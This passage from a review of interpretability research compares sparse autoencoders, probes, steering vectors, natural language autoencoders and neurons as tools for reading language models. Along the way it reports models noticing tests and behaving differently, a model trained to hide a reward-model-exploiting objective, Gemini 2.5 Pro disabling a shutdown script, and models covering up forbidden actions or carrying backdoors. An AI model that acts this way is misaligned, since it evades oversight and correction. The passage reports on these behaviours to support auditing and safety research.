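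The near-ties are therefore stronger evidence against the scores than against SAEs. If a score barely changes when the decoder is random, a high score doesn't show that the decoder found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues also present their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs, and they recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design. Their most worrying finding for SAEs themselves may be that, in a normal JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final value of 0.86, while most decoder directions had barely moved. Most of the improvement in reconstruction thus came before the SAE could have found many new directions.

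### Changing the design, the sparsity or the seed

In a Matryoshka SAE, the "starts with L" latent has to fire on "lion" because the first group of latents must reconstruct the model's activations without the "lion" latent. But that first group is a narrow dictionary, which encourages hedging.

Evidence conflicts on how well Matryoshka SAEs recover true features. They matched the known features best when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested them on SynthSAEBench. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with their own training settings and a different measure, which takes the most similar latent for each true feature. Matryoshka came last of four designs and TopK first, with average similarities of 0.38 and 0.83 when 100 latents were active. The ranking evidently depends on how the SAEs are trained and scored, so neither result is enough to recommend one design.

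The features an SAE learns also depend on L0, the number of latents active per input. If L0 is lower than the number of active features, training can favour using one latent for two correlated features, much as in hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warned in 2025 that a wrong L0 leads to wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues found that raising L0 from 20 to 100 increased TopK's average similarity to the true features from 0.64 to 0.83. In GPT-2, however, Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising L0 from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. A higher L0 may therefore help to recover features but make the dictionary less reproducible.

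Gerasimov and colleagues also tried to build a more reproducible dictionary from several runs. They pooled the latents of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained almost as much variance as a normal SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. Its autointerp score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, while its probing score changed from 0.656 to 0.673, which is within the usual noise of that test. The method requires training several SAEs to produce one, although a modest number was enough.

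### Changing how the error is measured

Two SAEs with the same design, trained on the same information, can find different features if training measures their errors in different units. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied this at the end of a network, where a matrix called the readout turns the last activation into logits and amplifies some directions more than others. If the readout multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the training loss as an equal error in the second, because the loss squares the error. An SAE trained on the logits will therefore concentrate on the amplified direction.

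Their method removes this amplification before training without discarding any information that affects the logits. In artificial data where the features existed before the readout scaled them by factors of up to 100, this correction raised the average similarity between the learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. When they generated the features after the scaling instead, the correction lowered the score from 0.836 for SAEs trained on the logits to 0.482 for those trained on the corrected data.

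An SAE thus does best when its error is measured in the space where the features are sparse, but nobody knows which space that is for a real model. Xiao and Wilson tried both versions on three small language models. The correction always improved reconstruction of the unscaled activations, but it worsened reconstruction of the logits in 17 of 18 settings. They also tested how well single latents identified a text's label, such as its topic or emotion. In all 18 settings, the best single coordinates of the activation, without an SAE, identified the labels better on average than latents from the corrected SAEs.

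## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

A dictionary may be useful even if its latents aren't the model's own features. It is worth training if its latents detect harmful requests or change a model's behaviour better than the alternatives. These alternatives need little compute, and include a probe trained on labelled examples, a steering vector computed from two sets of prompts, and an instruction in the prompt.

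### Detecting a known concept

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison of probes. It covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical, and is the source of the sae-probes benchmark. The researchers trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token. Five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to small neural networks, used the activation itself. The SAE probes used logistic regression on only the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The researchers hoped this would help when data is scarce or unreliable, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs has fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

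The researchers scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With so many SAEs to choose from, one of them will often beat the ordinary probes on the test data by luck. They therefore used separate validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two test scores. Suppose the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 in the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. Someone with access to both would pick the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower in the test than with the ordinary probe.

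| Condition | Range tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Up to 1,024 training examples | SAE probes won the validation on 14 of 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | SAE probe worse than logistic regression on average |
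| Unfamiliar test data | Eight tasks with altered test examples | SAE probe often worse than logistic regression |

(In the last two conditions, the validation data is misleading too, so they compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression directly.)

In one failure on unfamiliar data, a latent detected less than its description implied. The latent, described as firing on mentions of living rooms, identified English texts containing the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant, but on two tasks this raised the AUC by only 0.02 and 0.05, much less than the probes had lost on the unfamiliar data.

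Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that a weak baseline may explain this. The earlier study used one dataset and took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, not only at the last token. When Kantamneni's team used the highest activations on a sample of their own tasks, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also let the ordinary probes use the whole text, by learning one vector to weight each token and another to detect the concept.

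Across eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU to Matryoshka, probing scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant. These results are good evidence against using SAEs as detectors when labels are available, but weaker evidence about whether latents match the model's features. As Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, even the true features might give a probe only a small advantage.

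Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view of SAEs as detectors. Smith and colleagues published the team's negative results in March 2025. The main test was detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team had predicted that a probe on a few interpretable latents would cope better with requests unlike those it was trained on. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this prediction was mostly false, and that results on making models unlearn information were similarly poor. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

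### Steering towards a known concept

*AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, tests how well methods detect concepts in Gemma 2 models and steer the models toward them. SAEs were not competitive with simpler methods on either task. For steering, prompting the model to bring up a concept worked better than any method that changed its activations. For detection, taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept was among the best methods.

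The main reply, which Arad, Mueller and Belinkov made in 2025, is that researchers should select latents by their effect on the output. Researchers usually describe a latent by the text that activates it, but a latent that fires on a concept need not make the model talk about it, as the lookalike latents for "green" showed. Discarding latents with little effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as good, close to supervised methods. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, responds directly to the benchmark. The original result is therefore partly due to poor selection of latents. But needing a second test to find the right latent makes the method less convenient, and prompting is still hard to beat when the aim is simply to make a model mention something.

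Prompting is less useful when the aim is to suppress something the model has detected on its own. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed this detection by subtracting a steering vector, the rate rose to about 8%. According to Nanda's December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, they computed the vector by subtracting the model's activations on a prompt about a conversation with a real user from its activations on a prompt about being tested. SAEs did no better than this simple method, although one hope for them had been that they would supply cleaner directions.

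There is at least one published exception. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ablating SAE latents was better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when few labelled examples were available. This single case fits the idea that SAEs help most when researchers have little data to train a simpler method on.

### Finding concepts nobody asked about

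All these tasks start with a concept somebody has already named. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can't be used to find an explanation nobody has thought of, while an SAE shows whatever latents are active. Nanda summarises the DeepMind team's experience by saying that SAEs are "actually pretty great" for coming up with unexpected hypotheses, but lose to probes and steering vectors on concepts already known. As examples of discovery, Nanda and colleagues mention latents that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a person or place, and latents that revealed planning ahead.

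In the probing study, one latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences but often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Another latent in the study, which mostly fires on punctuation, distinguished human texts from ChatGPT texts in one dataset with an AUC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space.

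Kantamneni and colleagues don't count either case as a win for SAEs, because logistic regression could reveal the same problems. That is a fair test of whether an SAE was necessary, but in both cases the researchers noticed the problem through a latent before looking for it with the baseline. The single latent also did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, though not on the whole dataset.

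Model auditing is a more demanding test of discovery. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. Anthropic first trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases without revealing why. Teams of researchers who didn't know the objective then tried to find it.

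A team with access to the training data but not to SAEs succeeded, partly by writing a made-up private note as the start of the model's reply. A team that could only chat with the model failed. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*, a research digest, reports that SAE latents and analysis of the training data were the most effective of eight techniques compared later. That comparison is less convincing because the researchers already knew the answer by then.

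A follow-up with an AI agent as the auditor casts further doubt on how much the SAE contributed to this success. The agent succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The first SAE may have mainly helped the agent search for incriminating training data. It would be much less useful if a model's bad behaviour had no such obvious source in the training data, or if the relevant concept were rare in the SAE's training text.

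### Turning activations into text

A newer tool drops the dictionary altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an autoencoder whose intermediate step is ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two modules, both adapted from copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which an activation takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes a description of the activation, less than 500 tokens long.
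2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the description and outputs a vector. It never sees the activation.
3. The squared distance between this vector and the original activation is the error. Ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it.
4. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a lower error earning a higher reward. If two descriptions of the same activation lead to errors of 0.3 and 0.5, training makes descriptions like the first more likely.

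Without initial training, the verbalizer would produce nonsense, because the original model was never trained to process a middle-layer activation as if it were a word. Both modules are therefore first trained on summaries generated by Claude Opus 4.5, which are guesses at what a language model would be representing at the end of a passage. This training brings the NLA to about 30–40% of the variance explained, and reinforcement learning raises that to 60–80%.

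The main objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two modules could develop a private code that reconstructs activations well but misleads people. To check for such a code, the researchers shuffled the points in a description, paraphrased it or translated it into French before giving it to the reconstructor. The variance explained fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

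The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. The rate of such errors stayed roughly constant during training. Statements were more reliable when they concerned a passage's general theme rather than its details, and when they recurred on neighbouring tokens. Readers can't check claims about what the model was thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reliability only on claims about the passage, which readers can check.

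Causal tests support some descriptions. Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit", and descriptions of its activation at the end of the first line already mention the rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrot" with "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between their outputs. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd.

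NLAs have also helped to explain real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker, which led researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Researchers would have been unlikely to train a probe for this in advance.

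A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can describe combinations of concepts for which no single SAE latent exists. But the verbalizer that writes its descriptions is an entire language model and may add plausible inferences of its own, whereas an SAE's encoder applies only one matrix and a threshold. Nobody can tell which part of the activation produced a given sentence in the description. The descriptions also don't show how the model computes one activation from another, so they can't replace attribution graphs.

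NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, so running one on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

Other tools make different trade-offs. "Activation oracles" are language models trained to answer a researcher's questions about an activation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by as much as 10%. The Jacobian lens needs no second language model. It averages how small changes to an activation affect the output, and uses the result to list words for the concepts the model represents at a middle layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) made it more reliable by computing separate averages for different groups of activations and discarding the noisy ones.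 Its output is only a list of words, but each readout takes a single matrix multiplication.

### The auditing test again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate the same model with the hidden objective. The auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting documented flaws in reward models. This time, both the SAE and the NLA were trained only on general text, without the invented documents.

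Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an accompanying article, reports that auditors without access to the model's training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had latents for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

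The NLA had one advantage in this comparison. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, whose weights already contained the fictitious study, while the SAE was trained only on activations from general text. The verbalizer's descriptions of the study might therefore come from its own weights instead of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as bringing out knowledge already in the model. An auditor would benefit either way, but if the descriptions came from the verbalizer's weights, the result is weaker evidence that they are faithful.

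The choice of layer also mattered, since the output of an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When the auditor could search only the documents from the first stage of the model's training, it found the study almost immediately with keyword searches, and the NLA didn't help. Even in its best setting without training data, the auditor failed about 85% of the time.

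Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't mention it. The descriptions showed such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. These figures are useful for comparing settings, but they don't estimate how often the model believes it is being tested, because researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if even one description mentioned a test. Sampling more tokens would have given higher figures.

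### Two laboratories change course

On 1 December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced that it had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues want each project to target a safety problem and to measure progress on a task where failure would be visible, such as stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested. They used SAEs as a cautionary example. The team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but in hindsight could not say what a somewhat lower error allowed anyone to do. It learned far more when it tried to apply SAEs.

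They give two further reasons. The first is that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far away, while partial understanding has already proved useful. The second is that recent models are capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers can study directly, often with very simple methods. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and the team saw no need to examine its activations.

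Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but was finding it tractable to translate activations into text. It already bases monitors on such tools, though it does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

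The need had also become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's output may therefore reveal less about why it acts as it does. Lindsey also cites recent incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the model was "thinking". The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

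Neither announcement shows that full reverse-engineering is impossible. Nanda and colleagues say such work should not stop, and concede that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs. They disagree about how much of it there should be, but expect it to attract too many researchers because people enjoy it.

Richard Ngo, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected to this way of choosing projects. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that a demand for results within ten years would have steered them toward other work. Other commenters replied that most progress comes from small steps, which can reduce AI risk considerably even if nobody solves the whole problem.

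*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues more specifically that interpretability methods take extra work but have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so the research that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. On this view, NLAs fall short because nobody can trace their descriptions to parts of the activation, and the descriptions may be false. This seems too harsh on a tool that found faulty training data, but the paper is right that NLAs leave mechanisms unexplained. An NLA can show that a model suspects it is being tested, but not what produced the suspicion or whether the same mechanism will operate in the next model.

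*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both the DeepMind post and Leo Gao's defence of the ambitious programme, argues that each side is right about something important. The case for ambition also depends on how hard full understanding is, and the failures of SAEs may have made it look harder than it is. Cammarata (2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers should have been studying the network's own neurons all along.

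## Would neurons or weight components be better units than learned features?

Researchers turned to SAEs because a model's neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped to find some of the best-known polysemantic neurons, argued that the field had misinterpreted them. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability and so has a commercial interest in models being interpretable. Goodfire also published the main follow-up experiments and much of the work on splitting a model's weights into components, another alternative to learned features.

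### Rereading the classic examples

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, and it seemed to detect two because people sort the images into cats and cars.

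In another example, from 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread over several unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

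InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions were coarser, such as one for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things. This is the essay's best evidence, because superposition should produce more mixing in smaller networks. But an image classifier has to distinguish far fewer things than a language model, so it needs to compress them less.

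Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains how a neuron can come to respond to an odd combination of inputs without features being packed into it arbitrarily. The explanation is hard to disprove, though, because people can find a link between almost any two things if they look for one.

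### What 90% means

To follow the figures for language models, we need to know how their neurons work. Most recent models use a version in which two numbers are multiplied:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the input to the MLP block, and g and u are two vectors that belong to the neuron. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and its output acts as a gate on u · x. If g · x is 2 and u · x is −3, the activation is 1.76 × −3 = −5.3. If g · x is −2 instead, the activation is only −0.24 × −3 = 0.7. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed output vector w to the residual stream. Because the activation can be a large positive or negative number, the neuron can write strongly in the direction of w or −w, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, as a separate unit.

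In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier figures were far lower. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the definition of success all changed.

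Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Many of the seemingly unrelated functions of a Titanic neuron turned out to be cases where "boat" came next, which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata offers the number as a rough guide to how clean the network is, and it can't be more than that until other people have labelled the same neurons.

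### Testing neurons in one model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more systematically in November on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Together, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping only the 320 most strongly activated neurons and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

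That would raise a loss of 2.0 to about 2.06. On the invented curve used earlier to convert loss into training compute, this is like training the model with about half the compute. The real curve for this model may differ, but the damage looks small for an intervention at every layer. By comparison, inserting the largest GPT-4 dictionary at just one layer was like cutting the training compute to 10% of the original.

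Weak activations thus matter little, which makes the neurons easier to describe. Tigges and colleagues looked at which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation in a given context and which later neurons use its output. They call this set of neurons a subcircuit. They grouped similar subcircuits into modes, so a mode is defined by what the neuron does in the network, not by the topic of the text. For instance, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

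The number of modes depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as the same. A clustering method might also find a few clean modes in any direction, even one the model doesn't use. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline, which is the right control. Neurons are good units only if they are clearly simpler than random directions.

They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in several ways:

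- **Detection.** Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, compared with random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token where it fires strongly. Putting these predictions into the model recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
- **Writing new text.** The descriptions allowed a model to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

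Like the autointerp test in SAEBench, detection can miss bad descriptions because random text rarely contains the near-misses that would expose them. Simulation is a better test because it measures an effect on the model. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring its true strong activations would recover 0.008, a score of 73% means that the predictions recover about 0.0058. The writing test is also hard to pass by accident, although it doesn't measure how often the neuron fails to activate on text that fits its description.

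All these results depend on the text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The choice of text matters for safety because the behaviour people most want to anticipate is likely to occur on unusual inputs.

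### How many neurons does a token need?

The sparsity figure of 320 neurons comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, meaning those without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose:

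| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for the same model use only about 10 to 150 latents per token. The comparison is somewhat unfair to neurons, because a dictionary leaves out part of the activation, and nobody has matched the two for loss. Even so, an account of everything the model does on one token would be very long if its units were neurons. (An account of one behaviour can be much shorter, because most of those neurons will be doing something else.)

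Goodfire's choice of model probably helped too. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons inside experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and that the gap widens when the router uses fewer experts. Part of this difference may come from the router. If it sends only computer code to one expert, the neurons there will look specialized for code. When inneratom-ai replaced the router in two models with a standard clustering of the same tokens, the neurons looked almost as selective. The Qwen model that Goodfire used may be different, since its router depends much less on which token it is given.

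Goodfire also left the expert that processes every token untouched. Including that expert's neurons raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%. Most neuron activations can still be removed with little harm, but the headline figure of 7.8% understates how many are needed.

### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to account for half of a model's performance on subject–verb agreement, but fewer than 100 latents to account for most of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 paper from the research lab Transluce, attributes much of this gap to what Marks and colleagues counted as neurons. They used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the second matrix has mixed the hidden units together. When the Transluce team used the hidden units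 instead, circuits in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller.

They closed the rest of the gap with a better way to estimate each neuron's effect, called RelP. It treats the model as linear on the prompt by freezing the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and the nonlinear part of the SiLU. Each neuron also multiplies two factors together, and crediting each factor with its value times its gradient counts the product twice. If the factors are 2 and 3, the credits are 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add up to 12 although the product is 6. RelP halves both gradients so that the credits add up to 6. It needs one backward pass, while the averaging method of Marks and colleagues needed ten.

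With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on 40 held-out sentence pairs per task. Ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's ability to choose the right verb, so they were close to both necessary and sufficient. The circuits were about as small as those made of SAE latents and had no error nodes, which the SAE circuits could include.

The result shows only that the 200 neurons are sufficient when every attention head runs as usual, because the test set only the neurons outside the circuit to their average values. It also doesn't show that anyone can understand the 200 neurons.

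The same paper makes some progress towards that with the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. This result matches what Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a dictionary of 30 million latents, but it required no dictionary.

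### What neurons write

A neuron that fires on unrelated texts may still have the same effect each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it helps the model output "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

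They worked in Anthropic's Fellows programme and read the neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Multiplying an output vector by the model's final matrix shows which words it promotes directly, but later layers may change its effect. The J-lens takes those layers into account. On one token, a small push along the vector might raise the score of "John" by 0.8 per unit, on another by 0.4 and on a third by 0.6, so the average effect is 0.6. Averaging these slopes over a large number of tokens gives one matrix per layer, which turns any vector at that layer into a list of words. (For the neuron above, the relevant vector is −w, because its gate is open only when the activation is negative.)

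The more reliable version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey discards noisy averages. It also computes the slopes with relevance propagation, the family of methods that includes RelP's halving rule.

Shone and Dunlap used the lens to test three common objections to neurons, one of which is that a neuron mixes unrelated concepts. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so if that vector promoted both "John" and, say, words about farming, the neuron would add both concepts at once. They found such mixing in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

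The next objection is that neurons in different layers can't be compared because layers represent things differently. But neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers. The last objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, is true, and it usually takes changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow them.

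The 1% figure is impressive but narrow, because it counts concepts that a neuron adds at the same time, as read by a lens that can only list words. A neuron may still fire in contexts that no short description covers, and it may influence later attention in ways that don't show up as words.

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons from their descriptions, top passages and J-lens words. The chosen neurons mostly detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, which is a better result than SAEs achieved in AxBench, though the two studies used different tests.

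Neurons are especially convenient for studying what fine-tuning does to a model, because the fine-tuned model has the same neurons as its base version and researchers can compare them one by one. With an SAE, they would first have to check that its dictionary still fits the fine-tuned model. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons this way in models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours, and found that the neurons helped an auditor uncover them. In models that were supposed to have unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, they found that most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

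Neurons are also easier to evaluate because they are fixed by the model. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is the same unit for everyone who downloads it, whereas a third or more of an SAE's latents may change when the SAE is retrained with a different random seed. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced a public release covering 8.6 million neurons in nine models in November, so anyone can check a proposed description against the same neuron.

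### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Even if most neurons are readable, the superposition hypothesis may be right about the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects that if a well-trained model is short of capacity, it will compress features in the stream but not in its neurons. Compression is needed much more in the stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, 458,752 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap.

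Linsefors also argues that superposition in both places would create too much noise, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors therefore doubts that networks use constructions like those of Hänni and colleagues, which do correct the errors. VPD, Goodfire's method for splitting up weights, also found fewer working components in MLP layers than there are neurons. We would expect more components if the layers computed many more things than they have neurons. However, this result comes from one small language model, and larger models may differ.

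This view poses a problem for building general circuits out of neurons. The effective weight between two neurons depends on how closely the output vector of one aligns with the vectors the other reads. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016. If 10,000 earlier neurons with random directions were active at equal strength, their combined noise would be about 1.6, while a single perfectly aligned neuron would contribute 1. Real models can keep the noise lower because their output vectors aren't random. Still, almost every pair of neurons will have some weight between them, which is the same interference that hampered general circuits of transcoder latents.

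Using neurons as units also doesn't solve the problem of shapes. A list of the neurons involved in Claude 3.5 Haiku's line counting would probably not show the rotation, just as the list of latents didn't. According to the *Media Monitor* summary, Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

The same summary gives three reactions to the essay from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a top model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but thought it didn't significantly change the big picture.

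All three spoke before Goodfire published its measurements, which make Potts's charge of a hunch harder to defend. They don't address Hilton's objection. Even when we know what each neuron responds to, most of the work of explaining how neurons together produce the model's behaviour remains.

### Splitting up the weights

Neurons are units of the MLP blocks only, and the architecture fixes them in advance. Parameter decomposition methods instead look for components in the model's weights. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), these components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

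A small matrix shows how this picks out one division over another. Take the weights

W = [1 1; 1 −1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. One way to split W is by columns:

[1 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 −1]

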